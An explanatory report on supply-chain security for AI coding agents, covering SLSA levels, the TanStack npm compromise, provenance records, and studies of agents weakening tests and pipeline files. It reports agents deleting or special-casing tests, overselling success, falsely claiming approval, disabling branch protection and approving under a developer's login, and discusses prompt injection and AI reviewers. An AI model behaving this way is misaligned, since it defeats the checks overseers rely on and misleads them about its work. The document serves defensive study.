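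According to SLSA's *Build*, which defines the build levels, forging a Level 2 record takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one. Forging a Level 3 record should require exploiting a vulnerability that is beyond most attackers. Level 3 is meant to protect against tampering during the build, as happened at SolarWinds.

The Source Track covers what happens before the build. From Level 3, an organisation must show that it has enforced its rules continuously. If a change goes in while a rule is off, the claim lapses and must restart from a later revision. A conforming record at Bashi AI would therefore have shown a break each time an agent switched off branch protection, merged a change and switched it back on.

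A SLSA level doesn't measure the quality of the code, and the standard doesn't protect users from a company that ships malicious software on purpose. The level also applies only to the package itself, so a program built at Level 3 can contain dozens of outside packages that have no provenance.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Its maintainers used trusted publishing. On 11 May 2026, between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. Each package received two, a few minutes apart, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-45321* (2026). Every malicious version carried a valid attestation that named TanStack's real repository and release workflow.

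InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* traces the attack to the previous day, when the attacker copied the repository and proposed a seemingly harmless change. One of TanStack's workflows used the risky `pull_request_target` trigger, so it ran the attacker's code with the project's privileges. That code put altered files in a cache that the project's workflows shared.

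The maintainers then merged unrelated pull requests, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered files from the cache, and the malicious code in them read the run's identity token from the runner's memory. With that token, the code could publish to npm and obtain a genuine signing certificate from Sigstore. The attacker did not steal an npm password or modify the release workflow.

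The malware accidentally broke TanStack's tests, and both runs that published malicious versions ended in failure. A failed run should not release anything, because the workflow's publishing step depends on the earlier steps. But the malicious code ran during the tests, in a job that could obtain a publishing token, and published the packages before the run failed. Even a good test suite cannot prevent a release if the code under test can obtain the publishing credential.

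The malware ran automatically when a developer installed an affected package. It collected cloud passwords, GitHub tokens and other keys, then tried to infect any packages the victim maintained. It spread to more than 170 packages, including some from Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath, and it gave attackers access to Grafana Labs' repositories. Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack versions within roughly 20 minutes. TanStack learned of the attack from them because its own systems had raised no alarm.

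TanStack admitted that it had been careless, because GitHub had warned about the trigger for years. heise's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack removed the trigger, turned off its caches and pinned every action to a fixed commit. It also planned to require an automated security scan of its workflows and to assign owners to its workflow files.

### Whether the attack defeated Build Level 3

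SLSA's analysis of the attack rejects several reports that the malicious packages carried valid Build Level 3 attestations, which would mean that the highest grade for builds had failed. The attestations were valid, but npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. At that level, a hosted platform produces the record and users can authenticate it, but the platform does not have to isolate builds from one another.

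A Level 3 platform must prevent a build from accessing the platform's secrets, influencing a later build's environment, or putting false entries into a cache that another build uses. The attack did all three. According to SLSA, a platform that met these requirements would have blocked the route through the cache.

SLSA has an interest in defending its own standard, but the written requirements support its position. They prohibit runs from influencing one another "even within the same project", which rules out the shared cache. The attacker took an identity token rather than a signing key, so one could dispute whether the token counts as a signing secret. But it was enough to get a certificate, so the difference would not have mattered to anyone who installed the packages.

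The mistaken reports also show how easily people can confuse a valid record with a high level. In the specification's guidance on checking source records, users keep a list of the platforms they recognise and the highest level at which they trust each one. In one example, a platform claims Level 3 but a user accepts it only at Level 2. Somebody has to examine the platform to decide how far to trust it, because a valid signature can't establish that.

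According to SLSA, users trust every developer who can influence the pipeline at Level 2, but trust the platform at Level 3. A project on GitHub currently reaches Level 3 by building through a shared workflow that its own developers do not write, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow. SLSA acknowledges that this moves the trust rather than removing it. It is still an improvement, because a security team can watch one shared workflow far more closely than hundreds of separate ones.

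### What would have caught it

A policy that accepted only the expected builder would not have caught the TanStack attack, because the repository, workflow, branch and runner were all the right ones. The malware would have passed the checks in the table above.

Isolation between builds would have kept the altered files out of the release run. GitHub's later restriction on the shared cache would have stopped the TanStack attacker at the second step. But runs started by a push or a timer can still write to the cache, as GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains, so malicious code in a dependency might still spread from one trusted run to another. The change therefore seems not to meet Level 3, which forbids false cache entries from any build.

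Even full isolation would have limits. If a build fetches a poisoned package as an ordinary dependency, a Level 3 platform will build the infected program and issue an accurate record of the build. Isolation also would not have stopped TanStack from running a stranger's code with the project's privileges, the mistake that apparently led to Trivy losing its token. A draft for another SLSA track covers tampering with the build platform's core components, which is a different problem.

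Source attestations would probably have passed verification, because the malicious code was in the cache and the commits that started the release were ordinary merges by maintainers. Attestations would have been more useful against the Megalodon campaign, where users who required proof that two people had agreed to every change would have rejected the packages that Tiledesk's maintainer unknowingly published. However, few open-source projects with a single maintainer could supply that proof.

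Checking several attestations for every package in a large program takes a lot of work. To reduce it, SLSA defines a verification summary attestation. A trusted verifier checks the attestations once and signs a short summary of the level the package or source revision meets, and users check only that summary. This makes verification practical for more people but adds no evidence. A summary of TanStack's build and source records would have shown a pass unless the verifier had also looked at something the standard checks leave out.

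Independent rebuilds would have protected users better. A rebuilder is an outside party that builds a package from the same source on its own machines and publishes the result separately. It would not have loaded TanStack's poisoned cache, so anyone installing from it would have received a clean copy. If the build is also reproducible, meaning that the same source always produces exactly the same bytes, the rebuilder can compare its copy with the official one. Any difference means that something other than the source affected one of the builds.

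Comparing a rebuilt package with the published one takes time, however, and outsiders found the TanStack malware within 20 minutes. Developers who installed a package in that window would have been protected only if their tools had waited for the rebuilder. Many builds are not reproducible, because they include details such as the time of the build, and for those a mismatch does not prove tampering. A rebuild would also copy any back door in the source that an agent had written and a reviewer had missed.

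The simplest check would have been an alert whenever a package was published from a failed run. SLSA says this alert would have detected the attack within minutes and could have shortened users' exposure by hours. The detection claim is reasonable, but a saving of hours is hard to reconcile with outsiders having found the malware in about 20 minutes, unless TanStack could have responded much faster to its own alert than to their report. The alert would also have worked only because the malware broke the tests by mistake, and a more careful attacker would have let the run succeed.

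GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes another approach. Under staged publishing, a new version waits in a queue until a maintainer approves its release with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. A workflow can be limited to adding versions to the queue, so a token stolen from it can't release anything.

Staged publishing became generally available in May 2026, shortly after the TanStack attack. By September, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026), projects had to opt in to let a trusted workflow publish directly, and maintainers couldn't approve a version until npm had scanned it for malware. Long-lived tokens that skip the second proof of identity will be similarly limited to adding versions to the queue from around January 2027, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and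 GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026).

With staging in place, the 84 malicious versions would have waited in a queue for approval, and two failed runs would have given the maintainers good reason to look closely. But they had just merged several changes and were presumably expecting a release. Staging adds another human approval step, and a maintainer who approved releases out of habit might still have let these versions through.

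### What the records show about an agent's change

Build provenance starts from a commit. For the online shop, it can show that the invoice program now running came from the commit with the agent's two lines, and that the expected workflow built it. Source attestations can also show that the tests ran and a second developer approved the change. Some organisations check these records before they deploy. But if the agent had made the rounding error worse and the reviewer had missed it, all these records would still have been valid.

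It isn't clear how agents fit into SLSA's Source Track. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A trusted robot is automation that the organisation has authorised for explicitly defined contexts, and whose identity or code no single person can influence. This definition was meant for programs like Dependabot. It fits coding agents badly, because someone who can't change an agent's code may still be able to steer it through a prompt injection.

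The classification affects how many people have to read the agent's code. Source Level 4 requires that one trusted person upload a change and another review it, or that two trusted people review it. At the shop, the agent uploads the change and one developer reviews it, so on a strict reading a second human reviewer would have to approve it. An organisation can permanently exempt a trusted robot from the rule. A company that classified its agents as robots could therefore merge their work with less review than its employees' work gets and still document that it had followed its policy.

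The records are also reliable only if each account is used by the person it is named after. When an agent at Bashi AI approved a change through Manji's login, a source attestation would have listed Manji as the reviewer, and no signature could have shown that the agent gave the approval.

### How often agents leave no trace

Agents' work often looks like human work in a project's history. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories for signs of AI. Some agents commit under their own account, some add a line to the commit message or a suffix to the developer's name, and others leave almost nothing except a settings file. In a snapshot from December 2024, they found settings files for the code editor Cursor in 28,909 projects but could not identify any commit as Cursor's.

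Searching by account misses most of an agent's commits, even when they carry other marks of its involvement. In a snapshot from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus identified 850,157 commits involving Claude Code. A search for the agent's own account found only 28,154 of them, or 3.3%. The true total is unknown because none of their methods could detect a commit that carried no mark of the agent.

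A large share of agent-written commits can lack an agent's name. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes an unusual project in which language models wrote a computer-checkable proof of a theorem from quantum computing theory. The researchers knew that models had produced all 2,778 commits in the repository, but only 788 (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author, so anyone reading the history would have credited the other 1,990 to people.

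Researchers have also tried to infer authorship from style. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) describes a program that used 41 features of a pull request, such as the form of its commit messages and the length of its description, to identify which of five agents had submitted it. Its F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missed attributions, was 97.2% on 33,580 pull requests. *AgenTag* (2026) describes a related method that can also recognise agents it was not trained on, and reports that the code itself added almost nothing to the result.

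If the useful clues are mostly in how an agent words and packages its proposals, a developer could remove many of them by rewriting the description. The fingerprinting study leaves both deliberate evasion and human-submitted pull requests that contain an agent's code to future work. Fingerprinting could help a maintainer enforce a disclosure rule, but an inference from style is much weaker evidence than a record made when the agent did the work.

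### Proposals for recording agents' work

Several groups proposed such records in 2026. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft published in January, labels ranges of lines as written by a human, AI, both or an unknown author. It can also record the model and a link to the conversation that produced the code. The format has no field for a signature, and it explicitly leaves assessing the quality of AI contributions out of scope.

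Other proposals record what the agent did. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, a draft internet standard (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), defines a common format for records of an agent's sessions so that others can verify them. TRACE, which moved to the Linux Foundation in August, produces a tamper-resistant receipt for an agent's activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software library within ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of use.

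Kainan and Hershman, of the software company JFrog, argue that a receipt of this kind is incomplete because it doesn't link the agent's session to the resulting commit. They propose a signed in-toto statement for each commit. It would list every agent session that affected the commit, identify each session's log by its hash, and name the models, the accountable owner and any human reviewers. If a tool later turned out to be malicious, a company could look up every commit the tool had touched, which isn't possible with any of the usual records today.

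Kainan and Hershman put the log store and the signing key outside the tools that the agent can call, to keep it from altering the record of its own actions. They also treat a missing record as a failure, which matters because GitHub counts a required check as satisfied if the check was skipped. The system would still record only the sessions that its collector captured. A developer who pasted in code from a chatbot on another computer would leave no session for it to record. The proposal is only a design so far, and the paper reports no results from using it.

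Such a record could have answered some of the questions that Manji could not, including whether a person or an agent made the decision behind an approval. It would still depend on what the company entered. The reviewer field holds a login or an email address, which an agent may share with its user. In the paper's example of a developer working with an agent, the owner and the reviewer are the same person.

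TODO Group (2026), an association of companies' open-source offices, discusses a related experiment called OpenFab, which generates code from a written request, runs checks, and signs a record of the process. Someone other than the proposer must approve each change, and the approvals become part of the evidence. The group notes that running the same prompt twice may produce different code. Rerunning the agent therefore can't confirm that a commit came from a particular prompt, although rebuilding a program can confirm that it came from a particular commit.

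Kainan and Hershman also want software to judge the recorded sessions, for instance by asking a language model whether the agent kept to its task, and to store the verdict in a second signed record. This might catch an agent that followed a stranger's instructions, which a reviewer who saw only the finished code could miss. But the judging model would have to read the same hostile text that misled the agent, and the signature would prove only which model gave the verdict.

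## When agents edit the tests and pipeline files that check their work

A signed record can show that an agent's change passed every required check, but the same change may have altered the checks. Most projects keep the code, its tests and the workflow files that specify which tests the pipeline runs in the same repository. An agent that can edit the repository can therefore usually change all three in one pull request.

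At the online shop, the Copilot agent could use one pull request to correct the rounding error, change the test that compares an invoice total with an expected figure, and remove that test from the workflow. GitHub has traditionally run the version of a workflow file in the commit that triggered it, as GitHub (2026) explains in its announcement of new controls. The pipeline would then check the pull request using the workflow that the pull request had changed. Soualhi and Suleiman (2026), in *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure*, call this a "circular verification failure", because a pass gives no independent assurance when the pull request has changed what counts as passing.

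One such edit can disable several gates. In the earlier invented example, there were 10 harmful proposals a month, and a test suite, a scan and a reviewer each independently missed 20% of them. On average, 0.08 a month got through all three. If those proposals also disabled the tests, 0.4 a month would get through. Scans often run from the same workflow files, so an edit there could disable them as well. Only the reviewer would then be left, and 2 a month would get through. If nobody reviewed the changes either, all 10 would reach production.

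### Correct edits, careless ones and deliberate ones

Forbidding agents to edit tests would stop them from doing much of their work. Suppose the shop's test had the wrong invoice total recorded as the expected answer. A correct fix would fail that test until someone changed the expected total. But an agent that calculated the total incorrectly could also change the expected total to match, and in both cases the reviewer would see one number replaced by another.

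*FrogNano* (2026), a paper on training a small coding model, treats an edit to a test as legitimate if the new expected result is what the correct fix produces. The rule is sensible, but a reviewer can apply it only by working out the correct result independently.

Careless weakening of tests often looks like normal practice. Developers use mocks, which return prepared answers in place of a real component such as a payment service. A test with a mock can pass even if the real component would behave differently. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) reports that 36% of agents' test commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other test commits. Each mock was an opportunity to weaken a test carelessly, but many were presumably fine, so these figures don't measure how often that happened.

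The log of an agent's reasoning is usually the best evidence of what it knew, and so of whether it weakened a check deliberately. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) used a language model to judge such logs from 8,600 real coding sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and others from Transluce, the research organisation that published the work. The paper looked for agents that weakened monitoring or review without the user's permission, and counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. Severe cases made up 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.0% of the Transluce sessions.

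In some sessions, the agent reasoned that it should not disable tests and then disabled them. In another session, the agent deleted a failing test, noted the deletion in its reasoning, and told the user that it had converted the integration tests. Zhang classed this as overselling success. The 1.9% also includes unauthorised merges and false claims of approval, so it doesn't measure test tampering alone.

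A maintainer who sees only the pull request cannot see this reasoning. The changed lines can show that a check was removed, and someone who knows the intended behaviour can judge whether it should have been, but the lines rarely show whether the agent removed it carelessly or knowingly.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks where cheating was easy: flagging edits to test files, running extra tests that the agent had not seen, and asking a language model to judge the work. The language model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the extra tests added little. In a real project, flagging every edited test file would mostly flag legitimate work, and maintainers most need help with the ambiguous cases.

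### How often agents weaken tests

*Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, examined 114,134 pull requests that 391 Java projects merged between January 2025 and April 2026. Agents had left traces in 18,375 of them. Within the same project, and for changes of the same size, these pull requests added tests more often than the others and deleted them less often, so the study doesn't show that agents weaken tests more than people do.

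The least favourable result for agents is that 0.79% of existing tests modified in a pull request lost every explicit check when an agent was involved, compared with 0.49% otherwise. But a few projects accounted for most of the losses, and some of the losses may have been harmless, since a developer can move a test's checks into a shared helper. Milanese and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell from their data whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do.

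This measure also misses subtler changes, because a test that accepts a wrong answer still contains a check. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a constructed scenario in which a commit loosens a failing test so that it accepts either of two answers instead of one. A later agent, which has to tell the release owner whether the software is ready, notices the loosened test but reports that nobody changed the tests, although the commit log shows the edit. A release owner who relied on that report would have no reason to check the tests for changes.

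Deleting tests seems uncommon in other data too. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of agents' fixes for slow software, about 1% of the fixes that researchers read closely removed tests. Most of the test files that Codex changed were stored expected outputs that it regenerated in a single project. Regenerating them is routine after an intended change, but it makes the test agree with whatever the program now produces, including any new mistakes.

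Tampering is easier to find in training, where a model earns a reward for passing tests. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team reviewed one model's training runs. The model tampered with tests in 3.69% of runs and with the test machinery, including pipeline configuration, in 8.25%. Runs with test tampering passed 47% of the time and runs with machinery tampering passed 41%, compared with 60% for all runs. These lower pass rates don't show that tampering is self-defeating, because the team had already hardened the environment against some shortcuts and a model may tamper mostly when it is stuck.

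The new tests agents write may be a bigger problem than the old ones they weaken. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java projects but only 27.0% in Python projects. Any automated test of the remaining lines has to come from the pull request itself. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examines 5,439 patches in which agents edited tests while working on benchmark tasks. In 52% of them, the agent wrote all its tests after it had finished the necessary code. Only 8.7% had a recorded test that failed before the fix and passed afterwards, which is the usual way to show that a test can detect the fault.

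An agent that misunderstands a task can build the same misunderstanding into both the code and the tests. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, gave four current agents tasks in small repositories and scored their work with hidden tests. Some repositories contained a one-page file of coding rules, and one of the rules conflicted with the tasks. OpenAI's Codex CLI followed that rule and added a requirement that was not part of the task. In 11 of its 36 steps with the file, it reported that the task was complete and all tests passed. The tests it had added did pass, but its code passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

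The agents in Dhuri's study edited test files in 445 of 504 steps, as their tasks required, and never marked a test to be skipped. The 11 misleading reports came from only four repositories, and the hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading of the conflicting instructions. The result therefore shows how an honest report can mislead, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### How often agents change the pipeline

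*When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examined 8,031 agent pull requests from 1,605 GitHub repositories. Every pull request changed at least one YAML file. GitHub's workflow files are written in YAML, but so are many other kinds of settings file.

About 1.1% of the agents' file changes in Ghaleb's study concern CI/CD configuration (7,817 of 711,923). The abstract reports the share as 3.25%, but the body of the paper shows that this is the share of file changes that touch any YAML file (23,161). Only about a third of those concern CI/CD.

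The share of pull requests that change the pipeline matters more to a reviewer, because one edited workflow can affect how the pipeline checks every other file in the pull request. Ghaleb's comparison of merge rates covers 2,383 agent pull requests with CI/CD changes and 31,197 without, so about 7% changed the pipeline.

Maintainers merged 67.77% of the agents' pull requests with CI/CD changes and 71.80% of the others. They may examine pipeline changes a little more strictly, but the mix of agents could also explain the difference. The merge rate for Copilot's pipeline changes was nearly 18 percentage points higher than for its other work, and Devin's was nearly 11 points higher. Codex had the highest merge rate overall, but maintainers merged its pipeline changes less often than its other work.

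Builds succeeded in 75.59% of workflow runs when the agent had changed the GitHub Actions configuration and in 74.87% when it had not. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their regular code. The build figures are weak support for this, because a successful run means only that the workflow finished and reported no failure. An agent can make a build succeed by repairing a broken workflow or by removing a test that kept failing, and both count as successes in this data. To check whether a changed workflow still catches faults, someone could run the old workflow on the new code, or plant a known fault and see whether the new one detects it.

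Reported build success rates also depend on which runs researchers count. Shah, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of AI Bots Footprints in GitHub Actions CI/CD Workflows*, used the same collection of pull requests but counted only runs that the agents' pull requests triggered and that ended in success or failure. They report success rates of 93% for Copilot and 94% for Codex, compared with at most 75% and 64% in Ghaleb's study.

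### Whether anyone reviews these changes

Soualhi and Suleiman studied 26,999 merged pull requests from June and July 2025, drawn from two collections of popular open-source projects, AIDev and MOSAIC-3M. MOSAIC-3M includes 2,574 pull requests by people. About 4.5% of the agents' pull requests changed both application code and deployment infrastructure, and most of those edited CI/CD files.

Pull requests that change both application code and infrastructure tend to be larger, and size affects how people review them. To allow for this, the researchers paired each one with a pull request that changed application code but no infrastructure. Both had to come from the same agent, concern a similar part of a project, use the same family of programming languages, and either both change tests or both leave them alone. From the candidates, they chose the one with the closest number of application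 files. They dropped cases with no close match, which left 687 pairs in AIDev and 80 in MOSAIC-3M. They matched 79 pairs of human pull requests the same way.

The table gives the share of matched pull requests that merged with no review or comment from a person other than the author.

| Group | Application code only | Application and infrastructure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, AIDev | 47.2% | 43.1% |
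| Agents, MOSAIC-3M | 42.5% | 56.2% |
| People, MOSAIC-3M | 21.5% | 19.0% |

In both collections, the agents' combined changes that had no outside review merged in a median of under 31 minutes. Those that were reviewed took a median of about 50 hours to merge in AIDev and 16 hours in MOSAIC-3M.

Agents' pull requests that included infrastructure changes got outside review more often in AIDev and apparently less often in MOSAIC-3M, so the study doesn't show that agents' pipeline changes generally get less review than their other work. The difference between agents and people in MOSAIC-3M is more striking, though it is based on about 80 pull requests in each group. Someone may also have checked the code in a merge counted as unreviewed, since the person who ran the agent could have read it on their own computer and merged it without leaving a comment.

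Many maintainers run agents on their own projects and may see no need to ask for a review. Soualhi and Suleiman therefore looked separately at 2,232 pull requests from outside contributors without write access to the repository. Outside reviewers examined 82.7% of the human pull requests in this group, or about 4.8 for every one left unreviewed. They examined 63.6% of the agents' pull requests, or about 1.7 for every one left unreviewed. After the researchers adjusted for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents, which is not the same as 63.7% fewer reviews. The group includes pull requests of every kind, so the figure doesn't specifically describe pipeline changes.

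File data were missing for 18.66% of the AIDev pull requests from those two months, almost all of them from Claude Code. This affected 94.5% of Claude Code's pull requests, so the AIDev results provide very little evidence about that agent. The study also leaves out proposals that maintainers rejected. The agents it studied date from mid-2025 and were much less capable than today's. Reviewers may also have become more trusting or more careful since then.

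### Giving the checks an owner

Soualhi and Suleiman recommend naming owners for sensitive directories, turning off automatic merging for any pull request that touches them, and requiring approval from a person other than the author. On GitHub, a project can keep a file that lists the people or teams who own each path, and GitHub asks those owners to review changes there. According to GitHub's *About code owners*, their approval is optional unless an administrator requires it, so a project with a complete list of owners can still merge a workflow change that none of them has read.

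The list of owners is itself a file in the repository, so an agent could try to change it too. GitHub uses the copy on the branch that the pull request would merge into, so an agent cannot remove an owner and escape that owner's review in the same pull request. It could still remove the owner in one pull request and change the workflow in the next. The advice in a discussion of the same problem on GitLab is to give the ownership file an owner as well. GitHub administrators can also require this review through a ruleset, which is part of the project's settings and cannot be changed by a pull request. GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025) uses workflow files as its example.

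Requiring an owner's approval works better for workflow files than for tests. If one in 14 agent pull requests changes the pipeline, a small team can read those changes carefully. In a typical project in Milanese and colleagues' study, about 55% of pull requests involving agents changed test code, and an owner who had to review all of those would probably start approving them by habit. A team can instead protect a small set of important tests, such as the shop's tests of invoice totals, along with the scripts and settings that determine which tests run. The rule also works only if the owner personally gives the approval, which it could not have guaranteed at Bashi AI, where agents used Manji's account.

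### Taking the checks from somewhere else

A pipeline can also take its tests and workflow from a protected branch, or from a separate repository that the agent cannot write to, and run them on the proposed code. Editing a test then doesn't affect whether that pull request passes. Some AI benchmarks already do this. According to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, the scoring script for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug-fixing tasks, resets most of the test files that agents edited.

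Isolation slows legitimate changes. If the shop's protected test expects the wrong total, the correct fix will fail until someone changes the test in a separate pull request. A more flexible arrangement runs both the original and the edited tests and shows the reviewer which original tests now fail, so the reviewer has a short list of old expectations to consider instead of a long set of changes. Dhuri looked for work that passed the edited tests but failed the original ones, and found none. This is reassuring for current agents on small tasks, but the comparison would not have caught Codex CLI's misunderstanding.

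Something outside the repository must also require the protected checks, because an agent could otherwise delete the line that calls them. GitHub's new controls limit who may start workflows and on which events, but they don't require those checks. An authorised agent can still propose a weaker workflow and have it run on a permitted event.

A job that runs protected tests on unreviewed code should have no access to secrets. The pull_request_target trigger is a tempting shortcut because it takes the workflow from the project's own branch instead of the proposal, but it also makes secrets available to the job. Trivy apparently lost its token this way.

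Even protected tests usually run on the same machine as the code they test, so malicious code might interfere with the result. Dhuri reduced this problem by scoring the agents from records they could not change, including a log kept by a separate filter that blocked forbidden requests. An ordinary project could protect its most important checks in a similar way, for example by having a second machine send requests to the program and check the replies. The proposed code then can't tamper with the check, but the agent may still pass it without doing the task properly.

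## How well tests and reviewers catch a harmful change

A harmful change can pass every check even if the agent leaves the tests and workflow files alone. The online shop's test of invoice totals would fail a change that got the total wrong, but it would pass one that got the total right and also sent customers' addresses to a stranger, because the test doesn't check outgoing traffic. Tests detect only the faults somebody thought to test for, so reviewers have to find the rest.

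Most of the evidence on how well tests and reviewers catch harmful changes comes from experiments in which researchers gave agents a reason to cheat or planted the flaws themselves. Less comes from everyday projects, and very little from real attempts to get a harmful change past a reviewer.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

Researchers can measure cheating unambiguously by setting a task that no honest agent can pass. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took tasks from two coding benchmarks and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. Some tasks had one test that required a wrong answer, and others had two tests that required different answers to the same question. The researchers told the agents to follow the written instructions, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had cheated.

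On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time when one test was wrong and 54% of the time when two tests conflicted. On short programming puzzles with one wrong test, it cheated only 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests despite being told not to. Others wrote code that gave the expected answer only when it detected the test. Making the tests read-only prevents the edits but not this special-case code. Hiding the tests cut cheating almost to zero, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary tasks.

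Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the puzzles to three Anthropic models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. In 16 of the 55 cheats Ghosh examined, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the code, before running any tests, so repeated failure can't explain those cheats. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports a similar experiment in which GPT-5.6 cheated in 86% of 120 attempts, although it had never endorsed a shortcut when asked about 200 written dilemmas. Observing a model at work is therefore more reliable than asking it how it would behave.

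Small changes to the instructions can make a large difference.

| Change | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instruction to stop and report a flawed test (puzzles) | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Similar instruction (real projects) | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% | Zhong and colleagues |
| Option to stop and call for a human (real projects) | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% | Zhong and colleagues |
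| Notice that an AI will review the session | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 13% | Ghosh |
| Notice that a person will review the work | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 10% | Ghosh |
| Instruction not to write special cases for tests | Sonnet 5.5 | 37% | 2% | Ghosh |

Giving agents a way to stop takes little effort and is probably worth doing, although it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1 than with GPT-5. But all these measures depend on the model complying, so they offer little protection if a prompt injection has already made the agent follow someone else's instructions.

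Instructions can also make cheating more common. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat. Of the agents also told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. A pipeline that automatically merges changes once the tests pass follows the same rule, and an agent could easily learn this from the project's documentation.

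Vaid's agents also copied one another. Of those that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer didn't fully prevent this. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat also cheated, even though the cheat was nearly always marked as rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. If other agents behave in real projects as they did here, a rejected pull request could still do harm by remaining visible to them.

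Agents also cheat on tasks that they could do honestly. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 passing attempts for the AI data company Scale AI. On SWEBench Pro, a set of realistic software tasks, they confirmed cheating on 24% of the tasks that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for its later Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, the figures were 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. These comparisons are rough because the set-ups differed, but on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, the rate fell from 67% for Fable 5 to 11% for Fable 5.1.

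Much of this cheating consisted of finding the benchmark's own solution, which its designers had accidentally left accessible. An agent fixing a new bug at the shop usually has no such solution to find, so these rates are better evidence of a model's willingness to cheat than of how much bad code reaches production. That willingness seems to persist even without leaked solutions. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the leaks, and nearly every model tested still looked for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems.

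Sometimes the tests are too weak for the program. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own but not a second set that used several features together. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but the pass rate of Anthropic's agent Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and the worst gaps grew by about 27 points with each tenfold increase in program size.

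Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of cheating. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that only memorised the test inputs, but much of the gap could be ordinary failure to make the parts of a large program work together. In both cases the tests pass and the program doesn't work, so a team that relies on its tests has the same problem.

Cheating seems much less common in everyday work, where agents can do most tasks honestly. Severe cases were rare in the real coding sessions that Zhang analysed.

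### What AI reviewers catch

An AI reviewer can be very good at finding a kind of cheating it has been told to look for. In Ghosh's experiment, a model that read the full record of each session caught all 55 cheats and flagged 5 of 202 honest sessions. Fixed rules, such as flagging code that contained values from the tests, caught 27. The AI reviewers tested by Zhong and colleagues caught 86–89% of cheats on puzzles but only 42–65% on tasks from real projects. In one case, the reviewer accepted an agent's explanation that its cheat kept the program compatible with older versions.

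Asking an agent what it did can help. All 55 of Ghosh's cheating agents admitted the special case when asked for a final report, while the Sonnet and Opus agents mentioned it in none of 52 cases without being asked. A team could require a report with every pull request with little extra work, but it shouldn't rely on the answer. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, agents clearly explained the conflict between the task and its tests in only 27% of 264 cheating episodes.

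Clinton writes that the share of Anthropic's pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% as the company gained confidence in its AI reviewers, which must now write a proof that each finding is valid. Anthropic also estimates that its automated checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chat website.

These figures come from a company describing its own product, and neither measures how often the reviewers detect deliberate sabotage. A reviewer can leave a substantive comment and still miss the worst problem in a change. The incident figure is more useful because it starts from bugs that did harm, but those bugs weren't back doors, and about two-thirds of them would still have got through. Clinton says that Anthropic's staff test the reviewers by trying to insert malicious changes, but he doesn't give the results,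 which would be the best evidence on sabotage.

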